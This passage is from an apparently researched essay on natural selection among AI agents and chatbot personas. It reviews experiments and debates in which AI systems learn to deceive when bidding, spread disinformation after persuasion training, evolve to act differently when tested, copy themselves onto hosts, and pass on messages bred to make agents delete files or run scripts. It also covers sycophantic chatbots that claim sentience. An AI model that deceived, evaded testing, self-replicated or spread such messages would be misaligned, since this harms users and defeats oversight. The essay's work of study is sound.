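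If he is right, adding chatbots doesn't add variety in the desire for power, because no chatbot has that desire. But an agent can acquire access and resources beyond its task without wanting power, for instance because that is a quick way to finish the job. Heylighen's theory also suggests how the desire might arise. If agents had to keep themselves running, and those that failed disappeared, selection might in time give them their own equivalents of the bitter taste.

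Heylighen also expects models to absorb human values from human text, while Boudry expects them to absorb human vices. Both are probably right, and whether a model acts on the values or the vices may depend on its prompt and later training. Lineages could therefore differ in how power-seeking they are, and pass on the difference, before any selection for power-seeking occurs.

Selfishness may also be the wrong thing to worry about. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) cites a paper titled *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*, and several examples in this debate support that claim. The rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects without any intelligence, and cigarettes spread though they have no desires. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) includes a note asking any AI model that reads it not to make itself evolve, because replicators that evolve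 become a species of their own and species compete for resources, which here would include chips and energy. An AI lineage could take resources that people need just by multiplying efficiently.

Even a long search for selfish motives could therefore miss the risk from variety. Adding lineages is dangerous if the ones that spread fastest also do the most harm, whether or not they have such motives.

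### How near open selection is

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that reproduced without supervision would be dangerous, and Boudry thinks someone will probably release such systems one day, by accident or on purpose. The dispute is about how soon this will happen. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into host computers to make unauthorised copies. They claim that these abilities make open selection possible, not that evolution produced them.

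Selection needs differences among agents, which exact copying doesn't produce but a varied market could. A single countermeasure might stop all the escaped agents if they came from one lineage, but if they came from ten, a countermeasure that stopped nine would leave the computers those nine had occupied to the tenth. This is the clearest case in which, as Open Forum puts it, each new model adds fuel for natural selection.

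Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which docile AI systems hunt the feral ones. Variety also helps the docile systems, because a feral system that had learned to evade one kind of hunter would still have to evade the others.

The PNAS paper had asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry also objected to this comparison, arguing that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI systems have always been domesticated. The authors replied that they had made the comparison because people knew the routes by which such diseases emerge and could have restricted them.

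Years are a poor measure here, because software can reproduce far faster than bats or the viruses they carry. Boudry writes of thousands of generations of blind selection in one essay and millions in the other. At one generation an hour, a thousand generations take six weeks and a million take 114 years. This difference matters more than the age of the coronavirus, and nobody has evidence to decide between the two estimates. Lineages that redesigned themselves would probably need fewer generations, as in Lo and Zhao's comparison.

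Domestication might still offer some protection after AI systems escape. A reader of Boudry's essay commented that feral dogs descend from tame ones and still wag their tails, so escaped AI systems might keep much of their docility. *Self-Replicating Language Models* predicts that any such inheritance would fade, because traits that selection doesn't maintain drift away over generations. If both are right, the first few generations after an escape would be the easiest to deal with.

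The two sides respond differently to this uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment defines roughly as not waiting for scientific certainty before taking cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of society, they hold that governments must plan for that outcome. Boudry answers that the principle leaves out the harm of doing without a technology. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels, and for the suspension of a COVID vaccine over blood clots that COVID itself caused more often. But he accepts a stricter rule where a catastrophe would be irreversible, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

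So they agree on the most urgent measure. Precaution does not clearly favor having more or fewer AI systems, because a dangerous lineage and a shared flaw could both be disastrous. Rana and Singh add that regulators will find the line between breeder and ecosystem settings hard to use without measurable thresholds.

### Companies that breed under competition

Most AI systems today fall between selection by people and selection by the environment. Companies choose which versions to keep, but competition limits their choices, and they may be unable to detect power-seeking.

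Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has often made technology safer. Airlines compete on safety because passengers care about it, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades under strict regulation. They admit that AI has a much wider range of uses than a reactor, so regulators can't list its possible failures in the same way. They also admit that engineers understand AI less well. They still doubt that selection would favour selfishness, because the people doing the selecting would have some foresight and many different criteria.

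The failures in these examples, such as a plane crash, are public and harm the company's own customers. That may not be true of AI. If an agent collects data it doesn't need, its owner may never find out, and the harm may fall on somebody else.

A simple calculation shows when a company's choice will protect people. Suppose that a company makes several versions of an agent and releases the one with the best overall score. Usefulness and power-seeking both vary among the versions according to the normal bell curve, and the correlation between them is r. The company also runs a safety test, whose results have a correlation of q with true power-seeking. The overall score is usefulness minus w times the test result, with both measured in standard deviations, so w is the weight that the company gives to safety. If the test's errors are unrelated to usefulness, the chosen version is on average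 less power-seeking than the rest only if

w × q > r

The table uses r = 0.3 and w = 1 and gives the expected power-seeking of the chosen version in standard deviations above or below the average version.

| Safety test | Best of 5 versions | Best of 50 versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.35 | +0.67 |
| Weak (q = 0.3) | 0 | 0 |
| Fair (q = 0.6) | −0.27 | −0.53 |
| Perfect (q = 1) | −0.69 | −1.33 |

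With fifty versions instead of five, the effect is almost twice as large in either direction. More variety helps a company that can detect power-seeking, but a company that can't detect it ends up with more of it by choosing among more versions, even though nobody there wants it.

More choice can also let a company select for safety and still get a useful agent. With the fair test, a company choosing from fifty versions ends up with an agent 1.44 standard deviations more useful than the average. A company that ignores safety and chooses from only five gets 1.16, so its agent is both less useful and less safe. These figures assume that the fifty versions differ independently, and fifty light edits of one model would offer much less choice.

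Competition mainly affects w, the weight a company gives to safety. If both companies have fifty versions, the careless one reaches a usefulness of 2.25 and will win customers who care only about usefulness. The careful company may then halve its w, and a test with q = 0.6 would no longer lower power-seeking. Customers who can't observe power-seeking also act as breeders, with a w of zero, so their choices among companies can undo the companies' choices among versions.

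The test may also become less accurate with use. Heylighen cites Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target, as when teachers teach to an exam. If more capable agents are also better at recognising a test and behaving well during it, the test's errors become related to usefulness, and a company needs a higher w or a better test to get the same result.

Boudry cites Will Rinehart's observation that models have scored better and better on alignment tests, which measure whether they behave as people intend. Rinehart also observes that competition to release new models has pushed companies to build better alignment tools. Boudry calls this domestication at work. The trend suggests that companies give safety tests some weight. But the scores would also rise if companies were selecting systems that are good at passing tests, whether or not they behave as intended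 elsewhere. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the scores with how the same systems behave in ordinary use.

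## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

Theorists of AI evolution usually have to assume how fast each lineage grows. Since 2024, several research groups have instead let language-model agents compete in simulated games and markets, and recorded which ones spread. These experiments are small and artificial, but the researchers control what the agents inherit, what earns a reward and which agents are in the starting population, which nobody can do with deployed systems.

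### A market whose rules the agents don't know

The cleanest demonstration of selection is *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, by Charlie Pilgrim of the University of Leeds and colleagues. Each run starts with 20 agents that all use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. All 20 prompts are rewrites of one plain instruction to answer arithmetic questions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent gets the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

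An agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, the agent is fined 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there is no fine, but the agent pays one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes. An agent whose balance falls below zero goes bankrupt and leaves the population. Claude then writes a replacement agent's prompt by varying that of one of the five most profitable survivors.

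The agents have no memory, get no feedback, and receive no description of how the market pays them. They therefore can't plan to beat the market, and any change in the population must come from which prompts get copied and how rewriting alters them.

The starting prompts did badly in both markets. An agent needs to be right 80% of the time to break even in the first market, and the initial agents managed 37%. In the second, it breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, and they used about 309. In either market, the average agent was heading for bankruptcy in about five rounds. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition. (In the neutral condition, success made no difference to copying.)

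| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left | Share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy pays | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though nothing there penalised it, because it was correlated with token use (0.82 across all 1,751 agents). Agents that wrote out their working got more answers right but used more tokens. Late prompts in this market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Pilgrim and colleagues note that agents that use few tokens and give useless answers resemble the selfish systems Hendrycks describes, although no agent was pursuing its own interest.

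The token market also reduced the variety of lineages. In 8 of its 10 runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. Those runs lost whatever hedging benefit came from starting with twenty lineages, though that benefit was small because all twenty ran on the same model.

### Separating selection from biased rewriting

Accuracy could also have changed without any selection. When Claude rewrites a prompt, it may tend to add instructions such as "work step by step". Prompts would then produce better answers after many rewrites, even if success had no effect on which ones were copied. The neutral condition, which has no payments or bankruptcies, shows how large this effect might be. In each round, the experimenters remove two agents at random and replace them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents.

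In the neutral condition, variation and inheritance are still present, but good agents have no more descendants than bad ones. In the Price equation's terms, the change in the neutral condition estimates the transmission term, and the difference between a market and the neutral condition estimates the effect of selection. Only about seven of the twenty founders in the neutral condition still had descendants at the end, and the other lineages disappeared by luck alone.

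Accuracy in the neutral condition rose by 29 points. Pilgrim and colleagues report this change as not significant, because the p-value was 0.117 after they corrected for running twelve tests. Without the correction it was 0.039, and with only ten runs a real drift could easily fail to reach significance after the correction. They acknowledge that they can't rule out some bias in the rewriting.

This matters little for the token market, where accuracy ended at 10%, against 67% in the neutral condition. Any bias towards careful working would have raised accuracy, so selection must have overcome it. The accuracy market is less clear. Accuracy there ended at 94%, so rewriting alone might explain up to half of the rise. The true share is probably lower, because the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents per round, against two in the neutral condition, so its prompts went through fewer rewrites.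 The rise in tokens in the accuracy market was statistically indistinguishable from that in the neutral condition.

The study used one model and one kind of task, and the researchers adjusted some settings in a pilot. It shows that selection can transform a population of prompts within 25 rounds and that the market's prices determined the direction of the change. It can't show anything about power-seeking, because agents that only do arithmetic have no power to gain.

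### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Deception is more closely related to power-seeking than arithmetic errors are. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that it emerges spontaneously when agents improve themselves under competition. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a contract whose terms neither can fully meet. In one, a client wants a website for at most $5,000 within 14 days. The junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the senior developer needs 10 days but would charge $6,500. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the client and sees only what the bidders say. A second copy of GPT-4o audits the bidders by comparing their statements with the truth.

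The experiment used six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. After a bidding session, an agent reads the record, reflects on why it won or lost, and rewrites its own instructions. The experiment compares the same agent before and after this single rewrite.

When the instructions didn't mention deception, win rates rose from 2–10%, depending on the model, to 20–48%. The share of the agents' turns that contained a falsehood rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. But the agents already told at least one lie in 84% to 94% of sessions before they rewrote anything, so the rewriting mostly made them lie more often.

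The win rates are also hard to interpret. In the single-turn results before any rewriting, the two bidders' win rates add up to at most 16%, even though the client is told to pick one of them.

Ying and colleagues also gave some agents guidance on how to improve. After rewriting their instructions with encouragement to deceive, Gemini and Qwen won every contest in nine scenarios they hadn't practised on, compared with 11% to 22% for agents that had not rewritten their instructions. When told to win honestly, Qwen won 67% of the unfamiliar contests. Gemini and Kimi still lied under honest guidance. They did so in only about 40% of their turns, but they made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as rhetorical effort, although they define it as a count of false claims.

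Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can invade. Showing this would require a population in which honest and deceptive agents compete to be copied, but in this experiment no agent is copied and none dies out. The experiment also has no condition in which agents rewrite themselves without competing, so it can't separate the effect of competition from that of rewriting. The simulated client can't check claims or avoid known liars, so lying carries no penalty. Two human experts agreed with the client's choice in 96% of 50 sampled sessions, but they were judging the same unverified statements.

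### Models trained to please an audience

The best-known experiment on competition and bad behaviour, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, chose the one they preferred. The model then trained on the winning message and the reasoning that had led to it. In a second version, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

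The baseline was the same model before training. In head-to-head contests on new material, the trained models won, averaging 3 to 5 percentage points above an even split. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content, and the table shows the percentage it flagged before training and after the second version of the method.

| Harmful content | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
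|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 and 1.3 | 2.3 and 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 and 7.2 | 5.1 and 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 and 29.9 | 23.0 and 25.0 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.6 and 1.9 | 1.0 and 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 and 4.8 | 7.8 and 5.5 |

El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in social media disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's disinformation fell by 29% on the same task. The paper's abstract also combines results from different models. It reports that a 4.9% gain in vote share coincided with 22.3% more disinformation, but Llama gained the vote share and Qwen produced the extra disinformation.

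El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of biographies. Compared with the untrained models, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average and populism in campaigning by 19%. Election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%, so only the increases in sales misrepresentation and populism hold up. The sales result probably applies to human buyers too, at least in part, since people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

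The study has no equivalent of Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition, such as a model trained on messages picked at random, so it's unclear how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from further training of any kind.

The bidding agents and the trained models each changed within their own lineages and did not compete to be copied. The changes therefore belong to the transmission term and could occur just as well at a company with no rivals. These two studies are good evidence that optimising for persuasion can reduce honesty, but they don't support the claim that a variety of AI systems makes this effect worse.

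In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), a small model learned from its own experience over five rounds, in which it was given simple maths problems and then tested on hard ones. Versions with extra training in when to use tools did better than the original at first, but they deteriorated faster as the number of simple problems grew and ended up doing worse.

In *MemeEconomy* (2026), telling agents that their economic survival was at stake made all ten models choose harmful memes more often, by about 15 percentage points on average and 26 for the worst affected. The experiment didn't alter the models, so competition can evidently bring out bad behaviour through a prompt alone, without one lineage outgrowing another.

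### Selection for generosity, and against it

When researchers select among agents, behaviour doesn't always get worse. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play the Donor Game, in which each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In every round, the agents pair up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, which receives twice that amount. All the agents gain if they all give, but each does better in the short run by keeping what it has.

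No two agents meet twice, so generosity can benefit a donor only through reputation. A donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's earlier partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own. This continues for ten generations.

Vallinder and Hughes ran this experiment five times with each of three models. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three of the five runs, while populations of GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative in all five. Results for Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, and in several runs cooperation rose and then fell sharply. In the best run for each model, the average share of resources that agents gave away rose by 4.35% per generation with Claude and fell by 1.65% per generation with GPT-4o.

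They also let donors spend their own resources to reduce the recipient's, as a punishment. Claude's populations grew richer with this option, though they used it in less than 0.1% of encounters. Gemini's populations used it in 14% of encounters and grew poorer.

Small initial differences seemed to matter. In the two Claude runs that failed, agents gave away an average of 44% and 47% in the first generation, and in the three that succeeded they gave away 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation takes off only above a threshold. Five runs can't establish this, but theory predicts similar thresholds when a lineage's advantage grows with its share.

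Selection may not have caused the changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes therefore can't rule out that each model drifts in its own direction whenever it rewrites a strategy. They suggest testing new agents' strategies against a fixed population, which would hold everything else constant. The agents also knew the rules and that the best half would survive, so unlike the arithmetic agents, they could reason about how to win.

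*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four models, whereas an earlier OpenAI model came last in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment. The newer study used a different game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a Moran process, in which a copy of one member replaces another, and more successful members are more likely to be copied. The reversal could therefore be due to the models, the game or the method of selection. Still, it suggests that a finding about which company's systems cooperate may not hold after the next release.

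The rules around the agents may matter more than which model they run on. *CoopEval* (2026) mixed agents built on different models and added mechanisms designed to sustain cooperation. When these mixed populations adapted towards their better-performing members, selection favoured cooperation, and 90% to 100% of outcomes were cooperative.

The type of selection can also change how aggressive agents are. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a survival simulation in which agents could attack one another. When all agents survived but only some found mates and reproduced, attacks stopped. The agents had no instructions about how to behave, so the change came from the model's response to a different environment. A developer who retires the weakest agents may therefore get different behaviour from one who keeps them all and copies the best.

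### Whether the experiments test the argument about variety

The table compares the main studies on the points that matter for that argument.

| Study | What passes on | Do lineages compete to be copied? | Starting variety | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompt | Yes | 20 rewrites of one prompt, in every run | Accuracy and cost |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Written strategy | Yes | 12 strategies from one model | Generosity |
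| Ying and colleagues | The agent's own instructions | No | Not relevant | Deception |
| El and Zou | Model weights | No | Not relevant | Deception, populism and unsafe advice |

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to selection on a varied starting population. It simulates 512 users who begin with different preferences about which model their AI assistant should use and what general direction to give it. Less successful users tend to imitate more successful ones, and occasional mutations introduce new choices. The population fluctuated around a stable mix of types and never settled on one, but in the token market a single lineage usually took over. Whether selection eliminates variety therefore seems to depend on how strong the selection is and how much new variation arrives.

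In this study, the number of groups in which the researchers placed each user's agent before comparing scores also influenced which agents won. When they used few groups, an agent that happened to land among cooperators could look successful, and its strategy would spread. Using many groups averaged out this luck, and selection favoured strategies that do well against anybody. A company that judges agents on a handful of deployments is in a similar position to researchers who use few groups.

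None of the selection results above comes from comparing more varied starting populations with less varied ones. Vallinder and Hughes found that a population's average generosity at the start was associated with how it fared, but populations with the same average can differ widely in how varied they are.

Creating real variety may also take more than giving agents different roles. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) compares two ways of diversifying a group of agents that influence one another's beliefs. Giving them different social roles made individual agents change their beliefs more often but barely moved the group's consensus. Including models with different specialist training had a large effect on the consensus, about 1.4 standard deviations. The agents did not compete to be copied, so the experiment does not test how selection would act on that variety.

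*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) reports that 92% of Claude agents, 95% of Nova agents and all Llama agents in an economic game behaved as the same cooperative type, whereas people playing a different game were much more mixed. The researchers didn't give the agents different personas, so the uniformity may partly reflect a model's tendency to repeat its most typical answer. Prompts clearly created enough variety in the arithmetic market, where some agents used several times as many tokens as others. How much variety prompts produce probably depends on the trait, so an experimenter would need to measure it before the competition starts.

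None of these experiments measured power-seeking. The closest evidence is about how much agents take when the rules of a game let them. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) uses a simulation in the style of Sugarscape, a 1990s model in which simple agents forage for sugar to stay alive. But foraging is the task in such a simulation, so an agent that gathers a lot isn't exceeding it.

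In *Same Method, Different Task*, none of the 540 agents extracted the maximum, even though 141 of them could stay solvent only by extracting a lot and would have harmed no one else by doing so. Between 22% and 32% of those 141 became insolvent. These agents may have been following a cooperative script learned from their training data instead of responding to the payoffs. If so, a population of them would contain very little for selection to act on, at least until somebody trained or prompted a greedier one.

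### Populations that behave differently when tested

Measuring power-seeking in an evolving population is difficult because the population can evolve to behave differently when tested, a problem researchers met long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects stories, most of them previously passed on by word of mouth among researchers, about programs evolving in unexpected ways. In a well-known case from this field, a researcher tried to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy faster. He tested mutants in a separate environment and removed those that copied too quickly. The population evolved to copy slowly in the test and quickly outside it.

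Some organisms happened to respond to a difference between the two environments, and these survived the removals without understanding the test. The same could happen to AI agents. If a company withdrew every version that took unnecessary permissions during a safety test, versions that took them only when signs of the test were absent would remain. Greater variety among the agents would make it more likely that at least one behaved this way.

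### An experiment on variety and power-seeking

A direct test would need agents that can do more than their task requires. Suppose the agents do office work, such as settling invoices, on a simulated company's computers. They can access passwords, customer records, spare computing budget and a switch that turns off the activity log, but no task requires any of these. An agent's power-seeking score is the share of tasks in which it uses any of them. As in the arithmetic market, agents that earn too little disappear, and rewritten copies of the successful ones replace them.

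Before the competition, the researchers would assemble a pool of perhaps 60 agents built on several models and measure each agent's skill and power-seeking. They would form three kinds of starting population, each with 40 agents and the same average skill and power-seeking scores.

- Uniform: 40 copies of one agent with a score of 0.2.
- Varied in skill: 20 lineages that work in different ways and at different standards, all with scores close to 0.2.
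- Varied in both: 20 lineages with scores spread from 0 to 0.4, averaging 0.2.

The populations should start with the same average level of power-seeking. Otherwise, a varied population could end up more power-seeking simply because it started that way. Comparing the second and third populations separates the effect of variety in general from the effect of variety in power-seeking. The researchers shouldn't set the relationship between skill and power-seeking in the third population, because one of the experiment's main purposes would be to find out whether capable agents tend to overreach.

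Brennan and colleagues have so far tested their theory only on small neural networks, but they propose an experiment on language models. Each kind of population would compete in two markets. One would pay only for completed work, and the other would fine agents for unnecessary access found in random audits of the activity log. The experiment would test the prediction that agents which care only about the task thrive in the first kind of environment and die out in the second.

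Every selection run would also need a neutral control run that removes the same number of agents each round, but at random. This would avoid the mismatch in Pilgrim and colleagues' study, where the neutral population went through more rewriting than the accuracy market. Because agents might behave differently when tested, as the digital organisms did, the researchers would score power-seeking from records of ordinary work instead of a separate test.

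If variety feeds selection for power-seeking, the population that varies in both traits should end with a higher score than the one that varies only in skill, and the gap should be larger than in the neutral runs. In the audited market, the same variety might lower the score, because the population would contain more restrained lineages for selection to favour. The uniform population could eventually catch up through rewriting, in which case starting variety would affect only the speed of the change. The runs would have to last well beyond 25 rounds to test this.

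The researchers could measure the hedging benefit in the same experiment by introducing an attack halfway through that disables every agent built on one of the underlying models. A population built on a single model would lose all of its agents or none, while a varied one would lose some. They could then compare the work that variety saved with the unauthorised access it added.

Further runs would draw 1, 5 or 20 lineages at random from the pool without matching their averages. This is closer to what happens when more developers enter a market, and it would include the risk that a larger draw contains an exceptionally power-seeking agent.

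Ten runs per condition would probably be too few. If a power-seeking lineage took over in 20% of runs with one kind of population and 50% with another, the researchers would need about 40 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three populations, two markets and a neutral twin for each make 12 combinations, or 480 runs at 40 runs per combination. At the $10.21 that Vallinder and Hughes paid for a run with Claude, these would cost about $4,900, though office tasks would cost many times more than a simple game.

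The experiment would show whether variety speeds up selection for power-seeking under known rewards. But the researchers would choose how often audits happen and how much an agent's unnecessary access helps it finish its work, and no laboratory experiment can measure those values in a real market.

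## Chatbot personas that spread through their users

In laboratory experiments, researchers decide which agents to copy, but in the spring of 2025 chatbot users began to spread AI characters themselves. They announced on Reddit that their chatbot had "awakened", gave it a name, and posted its long texts about consciousness, recursion and spirals. Some also posted prompts meant to produce the same kind of character in other people's chats. Although no company bred these characters, they meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection if they differ, pass on their features and spread at different rates.

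### Lopez's investigation

Most of the evidence comes from *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), posted in September. Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and a few other websites, and recorded 115 cases by hand. She calls the chatbot characters spiral personas, after the spiral that recurs in their texts.

Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few over the next three months and a sharp rise at the start of April. Nearly all of them began in ChatGPT, apparently with OpenAI's GPT-4o. That model had been available since May 2024, so its release can't explain the timing. She suspects that an update on 27 March caused the rise. The flattering version that OpenAI soon rolled back came out at the end of April, too late to be the cause, and the feature that let ChatGPT remember earlier chats arrived slightly too late, on 10 April.

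In a typical case, someone reports an awakening in April, introduces the persona to various forums in May, and by June has taken up a project on its behalf, such as a website, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. Two kinds of project matter most here because they could work as inheritance. A seed is a short prompt meant to bring out a spiral persona in another chat. A spore is a larger body of text that defines one particular persona, so that it can reappear in a new chat or in another company's model. Users mostly keep spores for themselves, though a few distribute them widely. Lopez calls the turn to projects "very consistent", but she doesn't say how many of the 115 users took one up.

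She guesses, with little confidence, that between 2,000 and 10,000 people were affected. ChatGPT had around 800 million users, so even the upper figure is about one user in 80,000. She worked alone, mostly from public posts, and had very few full transcripts. She also had no comparison group of people whose chatbots produced such a persona but who never mentioned it online.

Public posts can make personas that ask to be shared look more successful than they are. Suppose 1,000 users have a persona that asks to be shared and another 1,000 have one that doesn't. If 20% of the first group and 2% of the second post about it, a search will find 200 cases of the first persona and 20 of the second. The first would look ten times as common even if no reader of the posts ever took up a persona.

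### What passes from one user to the next

The personas have different names, symbols and relationships with their users, from romance to friendship. A few reject the spiral theme, apparently because their users do.

Chatbot personas are most heritable within one person's chats. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, pasted the text into many conversations and kept revising it. The persona was copied with modification, but by a single person who liked the result.

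The evidence that personas spread between people is weaker. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced the expected kind of persona. But a seed may carry very little information. One commenter on her post compared it to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in a way they were already capable of. On this view, the model already has a tendency towards the spiral character, and the seed only triggers it.

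Some of Lopez's own observations fit this. Users were upset when others seemed to have stolen insights they had reached with their own chatbots, which suggests that the same themes arose separately. Most users seemed absorbed in their own persona and took little interest in anyone else's. Many of the forums had about ten subscribers, and only the founder posted. Lopez said in the discussion that it was hard to tell whether spiralism spread as a meme.

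Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested copying with AI agents in place of people. Each agent started with no memory except its own files, talked to one other agent and then lost the conversation. The researchers planted a message in the first agent and followed it through up to ten of these conversations. The message could last only if each agent wrote it into its files and raised it in its next conversation.

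The content often changed as it spread, because agents reworded it and mixed it with the default instructions in their files. A text about AI rights lost its claims about rights and kept only a custom of treating the next agent as a real mind. One about American technological dominance turned into concern for the Linux system the agents ran on. In one chain, the message passed to new agents as often as before, though its ideology had faded. In the Price equation, these changes belong to the transmission term, which here would outweigh selection for any particular belief.

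Word-for-word copying prevents the drift, and many of the messages that lasted best contained instructions to copy the text exactly. People who paste a seed also copy it exactly, but they don't copy the model's response, which depends on the model and the rest of the chat.

The experiments also show that personas can resemble one another without sharing an ancestor. The successful messages kept mentioning resonance, mirrors, echoes and frequencies, largely regardless of topic. Papadopoulos and colleagues suspect that models associate this language with ideas that spread. A language model wrote the variants, so its writing habits may explain part of the pattern.

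Training data is a slower route of inheritance, and some spiral manifestos are explicitly written to reach future models that way. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a persona or belief, then trained each successor on text from the model before it. An idempotent operation has the same effect whether it is done once or repeatedly, so the title implies that a tendency mostly doesn't grow from one generation to the next. If so, a persona that entered training data would need something else, such as users who preferred it, to become stronger. The experiment is more favourable to inheritance than ordinary training, where posts about spirals make up a tiny part of the data.

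### Whether asking to be shared helps

Nobody has measured whether a persona that asks its user to share it spreads further than one that doesn't. A simple test would be to post two versions of the same seed, one without the request, and count how many people try each and pass it on. Lopez considered a randomised trial in which volunteers would use seeds, but thought the warnings needed for informed consent would screen out or forewarn most susceptible people.

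The agent experiments come closest to testing whether a request to be passed on helps a message spread. When a message with such a request was in the file that an agent loads at the start of every session, the agent infected its next partner in 55% of meetings. When the message was in another file, the agent did so in 17% of meetings, mainly because it never raised the subject. So the request has an effect when an agent has it in view. However, both groups had the request, and the agents were language models trained to follow instructions. A person can ignore the request in a seed's last line and still share the seed because it's entertaining.

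In the experiments, overtly harmful ideologies, such as one calling for AI to dominate humans, spread less readily than harmless ones, such as a devotion to whales. None of the harmful ideologies spread through chains of agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Rewording also tended to make messages more acceptable to the agents. In these populations, both selection and transmission worked against open power-seeking.

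Harmful messages spread better when they were disguised. Papadopoulos and colleagues also used messages that told agents to do something specific, such as deleting a user's files or running an unknown script. Their algorithm repeatedly rewrote the messages and kept those that spread best. It found versions of all four instructions that spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and these versions presented the action as useful. Selection therefore removed messages that looked harmful but kept harmful ones that looked useful. This was breeder selection, because the researchers scored the messages and chose which to keep.

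### Personas with aims and text that people like

A persona that writes "share me" does not necessarily have spreading as a goal. *Persona Parasitology* (2026), an essay that builds on Lopez's work, distinguishes the persona from the replicator, the pattern of text that people and models copy, and treats the persona as a symptom. A persona could sincerely express goodwill while the pattern behind it spread by exploiting users, so a friendly manner is no evidence that a persona is safe.

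Lopez suggests that the personas might be roughly what they claim to be, parasites by accident, or deliberately preparing for a more capable successor. She thinks accidental parasitism is the most likely. She calls it parasitism because most of the personas seemed to reinforce their users' false beliefs, though she softened her claim about how many were harmful after a commenter asked for data.

Chatbots' tendency to agree with their users is a simpler explanation than a persona that spreads itself. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) starts from almost 300 cases, documented by a support organisation called the Human Line Project, in which long conversations with chatbots left people confident in outlandish beliefs. Users tend to reward answers they agree with, so training on their feedback produces agreeable chatbots. If somebody hopes that their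 chatbot is conscious, an agreeable one will say that it is.

The chat logs give this explanation some support. Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, which may be because the claims prolonged the conversations or because they had more time to appear. The sample can't show how common any of this is, because it includes only people who volunteered because of harm. The study also doesn't trace personas from one person to another.

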